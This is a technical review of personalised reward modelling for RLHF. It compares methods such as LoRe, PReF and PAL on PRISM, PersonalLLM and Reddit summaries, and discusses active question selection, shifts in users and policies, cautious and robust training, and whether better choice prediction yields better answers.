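On the Reddit summaries, LoRe's lead over the pooled model shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4 when each of the 20 raters supplied 50 more comparisons. The extra data raised the pooled model's accuracy by 4.3 points and LoRe's by 0.5. This is odd, because LoRe has more parameters to learn from the raters' data, so a shortage of data should hurt it more. LoRe does get 50 comparisons from each unseen user, which the pooled model can't use, but it gets them in both tests.

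The PRISM result is the most surprising. If LoRe used the same weights w for everyone, its reward would be w · Aφ(x, y) = (Aᵀw) · φ(x, y), a single linear function of the frozen features, like the pooled model in this comparison. LoRe's ten-point lead must therefore come either from personal weights fitted to about four comparisons per user or from differences in how the two models were trained.

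Four comparisons per person seem too few to explain LoRe's ten-point gain on real people. In Barreto and colleagues' simulations, personal weights did worse than the pooled model when each user gave five or fewer comparisons, even though the simulated users never made mistakes. LoRe restricts weights to shares, which should reduce such losses, but reducing a loss falls far short of producing a ten-point gain. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* also swapped weights between PRISM participants and found that another person's weights predicted a participant's choices about as well as their own.

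Differences in training are a more plausible explanation for the results. Bose and colleagues ran variational preference learning and PAL with the original code and mostly the original settings, and list no training settings for the pooled model. They trained LoRe's features with a step size of 0.5 and the other two methods' networks with 0.0001. Suitable step sizes differ between networks, so this does not prove that the comparison was unfair. A better test would keep LoRe's training settings but make all raters share one set of weights.

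LoRe's ten-point lead on PRISM may also come from a formatting fault in its released code, which let a model tell chosen answers from rejected ones. The fault is the same for every rater, so a model could exploit it without personal weights. If LoRe learned to exploit it more fully than the pooled model did, LoRe would lead even if all raters had the same tastes. This would also fit LoRe's accuracy, which was 71.0% both on new choices by PRISM's raters and on choices by unseen users. I would therefore not treat the lead as evidence of successful personalisation.

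### Other researchers' re-runs

Lee and colleagues reran the same methods when they tested their variational method. They retrained all of Qwen3, a 0.6-billion-parameter language model, instead of using frozen features, and made each PRISM comparison from the highest- and lowest-rated answers. The table gives accuracy for unseen users, who supplied nine comparisons each on PersonalLLM and an average of 9.6 on PRISM.

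| Method | PersonalLLM, very diverse | PersonalLLM, moderately diverse | PersonalLLM, similar | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 90.5 | 91.0 | 94.6 | 60.2 |
| Variational preference learning | 86.9 | 87.4 | 91.5 | 58.8 |
| PAL | 89.3 | 89.2 | 92.8 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 88.6 | 88.7 | 92.5 | 59.7 |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 95.1 | 94.7 | 96.4 | 61.6 |

PReF did worst on PersonalLLM, with 81.1%, 82.4% and 90.4% for the three population types. Lee and colleagues excluded PReF from some further PRISM tests because its performance was unstable.

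LoRe had more than twice as many comparisons from each PRISM user as in its original test, but it went from leading the pooled model by ten points to trailing it by half a point. On PersonalLLM, the pooled model beat all four earlier personal methods, even though the simulated users suit several of them perfectly. On the Reddit summaries, with 100 comparisons per rater, PAL's lead over the pooled model shrank from 4.9 points in Bose and colleagues' test to 0.1 in the re-run. PAL scored 59.1% in the re-run, the pooled model 59.0% and variational preference learning 57.5%. With 150 comparisons per rater, they scored 60.6%, 60.4% and 56.7%, and Lee and colleagues' own method scored 62.4%.

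The re-runs are not exact replications, since the base model and some of the comparisons differ. The researchers in each paper were also promoting their own method, and people usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. The ranking of the rival methods also differs between papers. When Shenfeld and colleagues adapted models to simulated users using ten answers from each, variational preference learning won 80% of the time against an unpersonalised model and PAL won only 59%, whereas PAL ranked higher in Lee and colleagues' tests.

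Lee and colleagues' gain of 1.4 points over the pooled model is the best result for unseen PRISM users in these two sets of tests, apart from LoRe's doubtful 71.0%. The gain depends on the cautious loss function described earlier, since with the ordinary logistic loss the same model predicted only 58.1% of choices, fewer than the pooled model did. Lee and colleagues' model had its largest lead over PAL, 1.9 points, when each user had supplied only one comparison. One comparison reveals little about a person, so much of that lead probably comes from better shared features.

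A larger network didn't help much. With a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning, moving from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised accuracy for unseen PRISM users from 60.6% to 61.2%. Accuracy is more likely to be limited mainly by how much feedback each person gives, or by how predictable people's choices are.

### Choosing the next question

A developer can get more from the same number of comparisons by asking questions whose answers are hard to predict from earlier ones. Shenfeld and colleagues do this when PReF adapts to a new user. After each choice, they calculate

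H = I + Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ,

where the sum runs over the user's past comparisons, d is the gap in shared reward features between the two answers, and p is the predicted chance of the user's choice. The identity matrix I comes from the penalty on large weights, here with a strength of 1. The estimated variance of the reward gap for a new pair is then dᵀH⁻¹d, and PReF asks about the pair for which this is largest.

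In the earlier example, the user chose the more detailed or less warm answer in three comparisons and ended up with weights of 0.59 on detail and −0.59 on warmth. Both diagonal entries of H are then 1.41, and the other two are −0.18. The developer can ask one of two questions next.

| Question | Gap in detail and warmth | Predicted chance of choosing the first answer | Variance of the reward gap | Reduction in the range of plausible weights |
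|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: detailed and warm, or brief and reserved | (1, 1) | 50% | 1.63 | 16% |
| B: detailed and reserved, or brief and warm | (1, −1) | 77% | 1.26 | 10% |

Question A is better, because B largely repeats what the user has already answered. The last column is the expected shrinkage in the area of the region of plausible weights.

PReF's rule does not account for how predictable the user's choice is. A more extreme version of B, with a gap of (3, −3), has a variance of 11.3, so the rule would rank it above A. But the model already predicts the user's choice with 97% probability, and observing that choice would shrink the plausible region by only 13%. PReF avoids this by generating new pairs of answers whose feature gap has a fixed length. A developer who picks from existing pairs should multiply the variance by p(1 − p), which puts A first again.

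Shenfeld and colleagues report a large saving in questions, but language models playing users made most of the choices in their tests. With real people, selection will often favour pairs between which the user has only a slight preference, and participants in the memory study repeated such choices less often than those based on a strong preference. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this random inconsistency, but not for preferences that a person invents on the spot, so the saving may be smaller with real people.

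### Choosing the rater as well

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the question and the rater together. Their model assumes a single reward function for all raters and gives each rater a rationality parameter β for each type of query, such as law or music.

1. Collect some initial comparisons on varied queries from several raters, and estimate the reward.
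2. For every available pair of answers and every rater, calculate how much that rater's choice would narrow the range of plausible rewards.
3. Ask the rater with the highest score about the corresponding pair, update the reward, and repeat until the budget runs out.

The score is β² · p(1 − p) · dᵀH⁻¹d. It is like the corrected PReF score, except that H covers every rater's comparisons and p depends on β times the reward gap. The table shows the factor that depends on the rater, β² · p(1 − p).

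| Reward gap between the answers | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 1.34 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.00006 |

Liu and colleagues prove that the most reliable rater is not always the most informative. Such a rater gives the most information about a close pair but the least about a clear-cut one. When one answer is much better, an expert picks it almost every time, which shows that it is better but not by how much. A less reliable rater sometimes picks the worse answer, and how often this happens indicates the size of the gap.

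They conclude that developers should not ask only lawyers and judges to compare legal answers. The theorem gives limited support for this. A developer who can also choose the question will usually learn far more by asking the expert about a close pair, as the table shows. Learning from a rater's mistakes also requires knowing β, because the choices depend only on β times the gap. The theory assumes each β is known, but in practice the developer has to estimate it from earlier data. A better reason to ask people who aren't lawyers is that they may want different things from a legal answer, but this model doesn't include differences in taste.

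Liu and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, choosing both the question and the rater gives estimates at least as precise overall as choosing one and picking the other at random. The sub-optimality gap of a cautious policy trained on the chosen data shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. Random selection normally gives the same rate, so choosing well reduces the number of comparisons needed by a constant fraction, and halving the gap still takes about four times as many comparisons.

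This kind of selection is risky when raters differ in taste. Ben's consistent preference for short answers gave him a fitted β of zero, which makes all his scores zero. The algorithm would never ask him another question, so it couldn't collect the choices that could show the estimate to be wrong. A personal model needs nearly the opposite rule, with more questions for raters whose tastes the shared features predict badly. PReF doesn't provide that either, because it chooses questions for one user at a time after the features are fixed.

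Selection also undermines the first bound in this section, which assumes that raters are a random sample. When an algorithm chooses whom to ask and what to ask them, the average loss on the resulting comparisons no longer estimates the loss for the population. A developer who uses active selection for training should therefore test on a separate, randomly chosen group of raters who answer ordinary queries. That group should contain many people, even if each makes only a few comparisons beyond those needed to fit their weights.

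## What happens when users or queries differ from the training data

Testing a reward model on randomly chosen raters measures how well it works for the population those raters come from. But the finished system's users may differ from that population, ask about other things, or get answers unlike any that the raters compared. The right remedy depends on what has changed.

| Change | What differs from the training data | Example |
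|---|---|---|
| Population shift | Who the users are, or what they ask | Students supplied the comparisons, but children use the system |
| Coverage gap | Which answers raters compared | Raters rarely saw the answer that would suit a user best |
| Preference shift | What people with the same recorded facts prefer | Next year's ten-year-olds like more technical answers than this year's |
| Policy drift | Which answers the policy writes as training changes it | The policy starts to write long, confident answers of a kind no rater judged |

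### Students and children

*Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* gives the example of a developer who collects comparisons mainly from college students and then offers the system to preschool children. Suppose students prefer a technical answer to a simple one by 1 unit of reward, and children prefer the simple one by 3 units. A student would then choose the technical answer 73% of the time and a child 5% of the time.

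| | Among raters | Among users |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 90% | 10% |
| Children | 10% | 90% |
| Choices that favour the technical answer | 66% | 12% |

A pooled reward model gives the technical answer a 66% chance of being chosen, so a policy trained on it favours that answer. More comparisons from the same raters only make the 66% estimate more precise.

A context model distinguishes the two groups. It learns a reward gap of 1 − 4k in favour of the technical answer, where k is 1 for a child and 0 for a student. A personal policy can use the gap for each user, but a common policy has to average it over all users. If a share p of them are children, the average gap is 1 − 4p, which is 0.6 among the raters and −2.6 among the users. The best common answer switches from technical to simple once children make up more than 25% of users.

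The developer has to get p from another source, because the comparisons contain no information about future users. If the reward is linear in the context, as in LoCo-RLHF, the developer needs only the average context of the people who ask each query. That average can differ from the average over all users. For example, children may ask nearly all the questions about what a star is, even if most of the system's users are adults.

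If all users share one policy, the developer can use a simpler method that needs no context model. Weighting each child's comparison by nine and each student's by one-ninth makes the data match the new population. A pooled model fitted to the weighted data then gives the technical answer its correct 12%. The estimate is less precise, because 1,000 comparisons weighted this way are only as informative as about 123 from the new population.

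The answer chosen most often may not have the highest average reward. Suppose 30% of users are children, who prefer the simple answer by 3 units of reward, and the rest are students, who prefer the technical answer by 1. The technical answer then gets 53% of choices, but the simple answer's average reward is 0.2 higher. Which answer is better depends on whether a child's 3 units really outweigh a student's 1, and comparisons don't put different people's rewards on a common scale.

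Neither weighting nor a context model works well for children if none of the raters are children. Weighting can't help because there are no children's ratings to weight. A context model that includes age will still make a prediction for a five-year-old, by extending a straight line fitted to people aged 18 to 25. If the raters' average age is 21, the child is 16 years younger than average, so an error of 0.1 per year in the effect of age becomes an error of 1.6 in the child's predicted reward gap.

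### Choosing cautiously when comparisons are scarce

Even if the population stays the same, raters may have compared some answers far more often than others. Reward estimates are least accurate for the answers compared least often, so the highest estimate is often too high. LoCo-RLHF includes a cautious policy to limit this problem. The policy's first three steps are the second stage of the fitting procedure described earlier.

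1. **Rotate.** Re-express people's facts, answers' features and the matrix Θ in terms of the directions from the first estimate.
2. **Drop a block.** Set to zero the entries that pair a discarded direction for people with a discarded direction for answers. They should be tiny, because each is roughly a product of two errors.
3. **Refit.** Estimate the other entries again by logistic regression, and call the result θ̂. If z is the vector of the matching products of rotated facts and features, the estimated reward is θ̂·z.
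4. **Build a confidence set.** Keep every θ for which (θ − θ̂)ᵀ W (θ − θ̂) ≤ C². The matrix W is the average of zzᵀ over the comparisons, with each z calculated from the feature gap between the two answers. The set is narrow in directions that the comparisons covered well and wide in the others.
5. **Choose.** Give the user the answer with the highest value of θ̂·z − C√(zᵀW⁻¹z), which is the lowest reward that any θ in the set assigns to it.

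Lee and colleagues set C to C₂ · √(r(d_c + d_φ)/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C₂ controls how cautious the policy is.

Suppose there is only one kind of user and three possible answers: A, B and a standard answer. Raters compared A with the standard answer 900 times and B with the standard answer 100 times. The standard answer has a reward of zero, A has an estimated reward of 1.0, and B has an estimated reward of 1.4. The penalty for each answer is C divided by the square root of its share of the comparisons. The bottom row assumes four times as many comparisons with the same shares and estimates.

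| Comparisons | C₂ | A after penalty | B after penalty | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.40 | B |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.94 | 1.23 | B |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.53 | A |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.42 | −0.33 | A |
| 1,000 | 20 | −0.15 | −2.06 | Standard answer |
| 4,000 | 5 | 0.86 | 0.97 | B |

The policy's choice also depends on which answer has a reward of zero, because that answer gets no penalty. With 1,000 comparisons and a C₂ of 5, if the developer measures rewards relative to B instead, B scores 0 and A scores −0.4 − 0.91 = −1.31. The policy now picks B, although no predicted choice has changed. A developer should therefore pick the reference answer deliberately, and the answer that the existing system would give is a sensible option.

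### What Theorem 2 guarantees

Let J(π) be the expected reward of a policy π over the users and queries it will serve, π* the best policy and π̂ the cautious one. Theorem 2 of *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* limits the sub-optimality gap. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π*) − J(π̂) = O( C* · √[ (r(d_c + d_φ) + log(1/δ)) / n ] ), with C* = √(z̄ᵀW⁻¹z̄).

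Here z̄ is the average of z over the target users and queries when each user gets the best policy's answer. The coverage coefficient C* is large if those combinations of users and answers are rare in the comparisons.

If the true θ lies in the confidence set, a policy's cautious value is at most its true value, apart from a small error due to the dropped block. The learned policy has the highest cautious value, so its true value is at least the best policy's cautious value. The only loss is the gap between the best policy's true and cautious values, which is at most 2C · C*. The comparisons therefore have to cover good answers well but can leave out bad ones.

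The next table gives C* for the common policy in the earlier example, where 90% of users are children. Every comparison is between the technical answer and the simple one, with the technical answer as the reference.

| Children among raters | C* | Comparisons needed for the same guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0 | 1 × |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.6 × |
| 10% | 2.8 | 8.1 × |
| 1% | 9.0 | 81 × |
| None | Infinite | No guarantee |

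The same factor of 8.1 reduced 1,000 weighted comparisons to the equivalent of 123, so a context model doesn't avoid the loss of information from sampling raters who don't represent the users.

The theorem covers population shift only if the developer knows the new population, because the cautious value is an average over that population. It also assumes that the same Θ holds for raters and users, so it does not cover preference shift.

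The guarantee is loose when some hidden dimensions are weak. The limit on the dropped block is proportional to s₁/s_r², where s₁ and s_r are the strengths of the strongest and weakest dimensions. This ratio is 0.5 for three dimensions of strength 2, but several thousand for the strengths in the paper's main simulation (about 6.0, 0.65 and 0.04). Losing a dimension of strength 0.04 would do little harm in practice, so the large limit reflects a weakness in the proof more than in the policy.

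### Tests of the cautious policy

Lee and colleagues tested the policy on unbalanced data. They used 20 facts about each person, 10 possible answers, a true rank of 3 and between 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons. Every comparison paired answer 0 with one of the other nine. The other answer was random in a fraction 1/q of comparisons and was always answer 1 in the rest. When q is 3, answer 1 appears in 70% of comparisons, and each of the remaining eight appears in under 4%.

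All the policies did worse as q rose. In every setting, LoCo-RLHF had the smallest gap, the cautious full-matrix policy came second, and the full-matrix policy that picks the highest estimate was worst. LoCo-RLHF's lead grew as the data became more unbalanced. Caution didn't help in the earlier test, where comparisons were evenly spread, so it seems to help mainly when coverage is poor. This test didn't include a low-rank policy without caution, so it doesn't show how much of LoCo-RLHF's lead comes from caution.

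The experiment's design also favours cautious policies, because the rewards of answers 1 to 9 have correlations of at least 0.94 across users. A policy that falls back on answer 1, which is compared often, therefore rarely loses much reward. A harder test would include users for whom a rarely compared answer is much better than the others. The simulated users also resemble the raters, so the experiment tests a gap in coverage rather than a change in users, such as from students to children.

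The penalty has to be about the right size. Lee and colleagues tried C₂ at 1, 5 and 10. The smallest value gave little benefit, the largest made the policy too conservative, and they used 5 in all their experiments. They could see which value worked best because they knew the true rewards, whereas a developer with real users would need new comparisons.

The experiments also used all the data in both stages of fitting, although the proof requires splitting the data between them. The directions therefore partly reflect random errors in the choices reused in the refit, so the confidence set may be too narrow. Lee and colleagues tried splits of 20%, 50% and 80%, which gave similar results. Not splitting worked best, which is unsurprising because each stage then has more data.

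Liu and colleagues tested a similar rule with real raters' choices. They trained a reward model with rater-dependent reliability on 42,306 PRISM comparisons, then used it to pick the best of up to 128 answers to each of 805 queries from another dataset. This was a test under distribution shift because both the queries and the model that wrote the answers were new. They compared picking the answer with the highest estimated reward with picking the one with the highest lower confidence limit. A separate reward model scored the chosen answers in place of people.

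| Answers to choose from | Highest estimate | Highest lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

Caution helped every time, by 1% to 2%. In three other versions of the selection rule, it helped in 12 of 15 cases. Both rules did about 50 points worse with 128 answers to choose from than with 40. With more answers available, a rule is more likely to pick one that the reward model badly overrates. The confidence limits cover errors from having too few comparisons, but not errors that arise because the reward isn't a weighted sum of the features.

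### Training for the worst-off group

A developer may know which groups will use the system but not in what proportions. One response is to train for the worst possible mix. For any policy, that mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so this means minimising the highest group loss.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, modify direct preference optimisation to give more weight to groups with higher losses. They add the group's name to the query so the policy can answer each group differently. Each training step draws one comparison, raises its group's weight in proportion to the loss, and then updates the policy using the new weight. If two groups start with equal weights, their average losses stay at 0.4 and 0.9, and the step size is 0.1, the second group has about 92% of the weight after 50 steps.

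If the query doesn't name the group, a policy trained with the same objective learns no preference between the two answers. This is because the loss is equal for students and children only when the reward gap is zero, and any other gap makes one group worse off. The resulting policy is safe against every mix of students and children, but for a population that is 90% children, it is much worse than a policy that always gives the simple answer.

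A group can also have a high loss because its members disagree with each other. If they split evenly on every pair, no model can bring their average loss below 0.69. A group that splits 90 to 10 could reach 0.33, but the procedure may leave it at 0.6 while adding more weight to the evenly split group, whose loss it can't reduce.

Ramesh and colleagues ran simulations with 300 comparisons and two groups that differed in size, in how hard their preferences were to learn, or in both. Their method had a lower worst-group loss than standard training in all three cases. It also beat a simpler method that weights each comparison in inverse proportion to its group's size, although by less when the groups differed only in size.

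They also trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, they treated the country's most popular answer as chosen and a random other answer as rejected. The method improved the results for the worst-off country and narrowed the differences between countries. Egypt and Japan apparently had the worst results at the start. Japan had the most data, so correcting only for group size would have given less weight to a country that needed more.

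All five countries appear in both training and testing, so the result doesn't show what happens with a new country. Each country's majority answer also hides disagreement within that country. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no significant advantage when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn, and that it can lower average performance.

### Distributionally robust training

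Distributionally robust training needs no group labels. The developer defines an ambiguity set, which contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the observed one, and trains the policy to do as well as possible on the distribution in that set where it performs worst. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this to robust control, which also prepares for the worst case, to guard against errors in a model of how a system behaves.

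*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a version that is simple enough to work through by hand. If a share q of people choose the first answer, the method allows any share p with

(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ R,

where the developer picks R. For students and children, q is 0.66. With R at 0.1, the worst case for the technical answer is 51%, so the learned reward gap falls from 0.68 to 0.05. The true figure for the new users is 12%, and R would have to be 1.34 to allow for it. But with R that large, the worst case reverses every majority below 88%, and the model learns no preference from any of those comparisons. Robust training can guard against small changes, but for one this large it is far better to know who the users are.

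The set also depends on how the developer measures distance. With the Kullback-Leibler or chi-squared divergence, the set around a collection of comparisons contains only reweighted versions of it. These can give more weight to the few children in the data, but can't add children if there are none. With a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far data points have to move, the set can also include queries and answers slightly different from those observed.

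Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, develop methods for all three distances. They prove that the squared error of the policy's parameters shrinks in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of parameters, the same rate as ordinary training. The error is measured from the policy that is best in the worst case, which may work poorly for the users who actually arrive. The proof requires good coverage under every distribution in the ambiguity set.

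Their methods beat earlier robust methods and ordinary ones in three settings, including on mixtures of preferences not used in training. In one setting, the preferences were combinations of scores from an existing reward model, so they resemble simulated users more than a new group of people. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) measures robustness on maths and coding problems, where people's tastes matter little.

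*TPO* (2026) fits the problem of differing raters more closely. It allows separately for changes in the groups' proportions, in the queries each group asks, and in what a group prefers for a given query and pair of answers. Training for the worst-off group covers only the first of these. TPO is one of the few methods that allow for the third, called preference shift, though only up to a limit the developer must choose.

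### Correcting the reward model as the policy changes

Training the policy also causes a shift. Raters usually compare answers from the starting model, but the policy's answers become less like those as training goes on. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that collecting more comparisons of the starting model's answers may not fix this. If no reward model of the chosen form is right everywhere, the one that fits those answers best usually won't fit the new answers best.

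They refit the reward model to the old comparisons, giving more weight to those whose answers the current policy is more likely to write. The weight of a comparison is

[π(chosen) · π(rejected)] / [π₀(chosen) · π₀(rejected)],

where π is the answer's probability under the current policy and π₀ its probability under the starting model. If the policy has become three times as likely to write the chosen answer and half as likely to write the rejected one, the weight is 1.5. The method needs no new comparisons.

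These weights quickly become extreme. If two answers have 200 tokens each and every token has become 1% more likely, the weight is about 54. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power of 0.001 in their main experiments, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014.

The reward model was refit between rounds of policy training. A large reward model was used in place of people to label the comparisons and to judge the final policies against reference answers.

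| Model and task | Standard training | Three corrected rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Much of the improvement seems to come from penalising the policy in each new round for drifting from its latest version instead of from the starting model, which lets it move further. In a single run on summaries, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. With the correction as well, the win rate was 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. Because the weights are nearly equal, the results also need to be compared with those from a reward model refitted with exactly equal weights, but that comparison is missing.

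The method also requires the starting model's probability for every answer that raters saw, which rules out much of PRISM because its answers came from 21 models, some of them closed. And it assumes one reward for everyone. If the policy is personalised, its answers drift in a different direction for each user, and the shared reward features have to stay accurate in all of those directions.

### The change that old comparisons cannot correct

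| Remedy | Change it addresses | What the developer must know or choose |
|---|---|---|
| Context model, or weighted comparisons | Population shift | The new population's make-up |
| Cautious choice | Coverage gap, and some policy drift | The size of the penalty and the reference answer |
| Training for the worst-off group | Population shift among known groups | Each rater's group |
| Distributionally robust training | Small changes of several kinds | How large a change to allow |
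| Refitting the reward model with weights | Policy drift | The starting model's probability for each answer |

None of these remedies can correct a preference shift. If the new children have had science lessons and like technical answers, a context model trained on other children will recommend the simple answer with high confidence. The same problem arises if the raters' choices reflected temporary conditions, such as the strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect. Robust training can make the policy rely less on the old preferences, but the old comparisons contain no information about the new preferences. Lee and colleagues leave preference changes over time to future work.

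The developer therefore needs some comparisons from the new users, but a few are enough for a first check. Suppose the model predicts that 12% of these users will choose the technical answer, and the developer asks 20 different users. If the prediction is right, the chance that seven or more will choose it is only 0.5%. If users are evenly split, the chance is 94%. The developer should also record whether each person is a child or a student. Too many technical choices among the children would suggest a preference shift, while more students than expected would mean that the developer had the population wrong.

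## Whether better predictions of a user's choices lead to better answers

Most of the results so far measure how often a model correctly predicts which of two existing answers a person will choose. Users see only the answers the policy writes, so a better personal reward helps them only if the system can use it to produce answers they like more.

### Turning a personal reward into answers

The simplest way to use a personal reward model is best-of-n selection. The policy generates n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. All users can share the same policy, but it has to generate n answers for each query instead of one.

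Reward-guided decoding applies the reward while the policy is still writing. At each step, it considers the most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words) and picks the one with the highest value of

log(probability under the policy) + λ × (reward of the answer so far, including this token).

Suppose the policy gives "However" a probability of 0.5 and "Yes" a probability of 0.2, and the user's reward is 1 for an answer that starts with "Yes" and 0 for one that starts with "However". With λ at 1, their values (log probability plus λ times reward) are −0.69 and −0.61 respectively, so the answer starts with "Yes". With λ at 0.5, they are −0.69 and −1.11, so it starts with "However". The weakness is that a reward model trained on complete answers has to score incomplete ones.

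A developer can also fine-tune one model for each reward feature and take a weighted average of the models' parameters, as *Rewarded soups* (2023) proposes. For a user who puts 0.7 of their weight on detail and 0.3 on warmth, each parameter is 0.7 times its value in the detail model plus 0.3 times its value in the warmth model. This requires no training for the individual user, but it relies on the averaged model also working well, which researchers have observed and not proved in general.

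Finally, the policy can take a representation of the user as an input. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues place ten learned vectors in front of the query. Each user's vectors are weighted sums of vectors from a shared bank, so only the weights are specific to the user, much like user weights on shared reward features. They train the bank, the weights and the policy together with a version of direct preference optimisation. Each comparison enters the loss twice, once with the rater's own vectors and once with a generic set that the system can use for users not seen in training.

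### Picking the best of many answers

Accuracy on pairs can be a poor guide to best-of-n selection, which depends only on the top-ranked answer. Ten answers form 45 pairs. A reward model that puts the worst answer first but ranks the other nine perfectly gets 36 pairs right, or 80%, and always picks the worst answer. A reward model that puts the best answer first and ranks the rest at random gets 60% of pairs right on average and always picks the best. Predicted probabilities can also improve without changing any pick, as they do with Raj's corrections for raters' use of the scale.

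Barreto and colleagues tested whether a personal reward model chooses better answers for their simulated users than a pooled one. Two language models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B, each wrote 20 answers to every test query. The pooled model and a personal model fitted to 30 of the user's comparisons then each picked from up to 40 answers. The researchers compared the picks using the formula that defines each of the 500 users. The personal model won more often, and its share of wins grew with the number of answers. The answers in the training data came from other models, so the shared reward features transferred to text from new models.

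In the earlier test of a reward model trained on PRISM, choosing from more answers eventually led to worse choices. Barreto and colleagues' users are easier to choose answers for because their preferences fit the model's assumptions exactly, so the model is less likely to badly overrate an answer.

### Steering an answer as it is written

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether accurate reward models also steer generation well in reward-guided decoding. They defined policy accuracy as the share of held-out answer pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher decoding score, which combines the policy and the reward. They compared the rankings of methods by reward accuracy and by policy accuracy using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of methods that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite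 orders.

On a version of the Reddit summary data with simple stylistic preferences, τ was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on policy size, so the two measures put 54% to 66% of pairs of methods in the same order. (Raj attributes these figures to Pref-LaMP, a different dataset from the same paper.) On PRISM, τ was between 0.17 and 0.29.

These correlations are too uncertain to show that reward accuracy is useless. Only eight methods have both scores on the Reddit data, and two unrelated rankings of eight items typically have a τ of about 0.3 or −0.3. LoRe's accuracy did carry over from its reward (83%) to its policy (81%), while the unsteered policies scored 62% to 65%.

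Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP to examine the answers themselves. Each query is the abstract of a research paper, the chosen answer is that paper's title, and the rejected answer is the title of another paper with a similar abstract. The team generated a title with each method and used ROUGE-1, a standard score, to measure how many words it shared with the original title. These are the results with a 7-billion-parameter policy.

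| Method | Pairs the reward model ranks correctly | ROUGE-1 of the titles written |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| Eight of the user's past choices in the prompt, picked at random | – | 47.4 |
| Eight past choices in the prompt, picked for relevance | – | 48.9 |

Rezk and colleagues conclude that ranking answers well doesn't lead to writing them well, but their pair test is a poor measure of how well a model has learned an author's style. The rejected title belongs to a different paper, so a model can often rule it out from the abstract without knowing anything about the author. The first three steered scores are also so close that the rewards probably had little effect on the titles, however accurate the rewards were.

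Putting past choices in the prompt worked best with the larger policies, although earlier tests found that language models made poor use of such examples. Here the chosen titles are the author's own writing, which a model can imitate directly, whereas in ordinary preference data the user has only picked between answers that other models wrote.

The same experiment shows why a reward model should not be used to evaluate answers it helped to produce. The pooled reward model scored the titles it had steered above unsteered ones 99.9% of the time, although their ROUGE-1 score was only half a point higher.

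### Answers that meet or miss a personal rubric

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test in which the two answers to each question should differ mainly in whether they suit the user. The researchers took 2,830 questions from an existing dataset that lists what each asker wanted the answer to cover. Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and another that avoided them. Annotators rated how well the answers met the personal points on a scale of 1 to 5, giving 4.8 to 4.9 to the answers written to cover them and 1.4 to 1.5 to the others.

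| Reward model | What it knows about the user | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | Nothing | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| InternLM2 7B | Nothing | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Variational preference learning | Past questions | 62.7% | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| PAL | Past questions | 52.0% | 56.7% | 57.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | The points the user wanted covered | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

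The general models do surprisingly well given that they have no information about the user. If a model predicts some pairs correctly without that information and guesses on the rest, 76% accuracy means it has to guess on only about half of the pairs. Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between what individual users want and general good sense. The rejected answers were also somewhat worse in general, with average helpfulness of 4.3 to 4.6, against 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones.

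The low scores of the personal models are weak evidence against them because the team trained them on a different dataset and had to adapt methods that normally learn from several choices per user. The benchmark has only one question per user. Adding a user's past questions directly to the input made general reward models less accurate. Using a separate model to turn those questions into a list of what the user likely wants restored the original accuracy and often improved on it.

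Ma and colleagues also checked whether benchmark accuracy predicts the quality of a policy's answers. They used six general reward models to pick the best of 16 answers and to train a small policy by reinforcement learning. Another language model scored how well the answers met each user's wishes. The table shows averages across the three subject areas.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Answer score, best of 16 | Answer score, trained policy |
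|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
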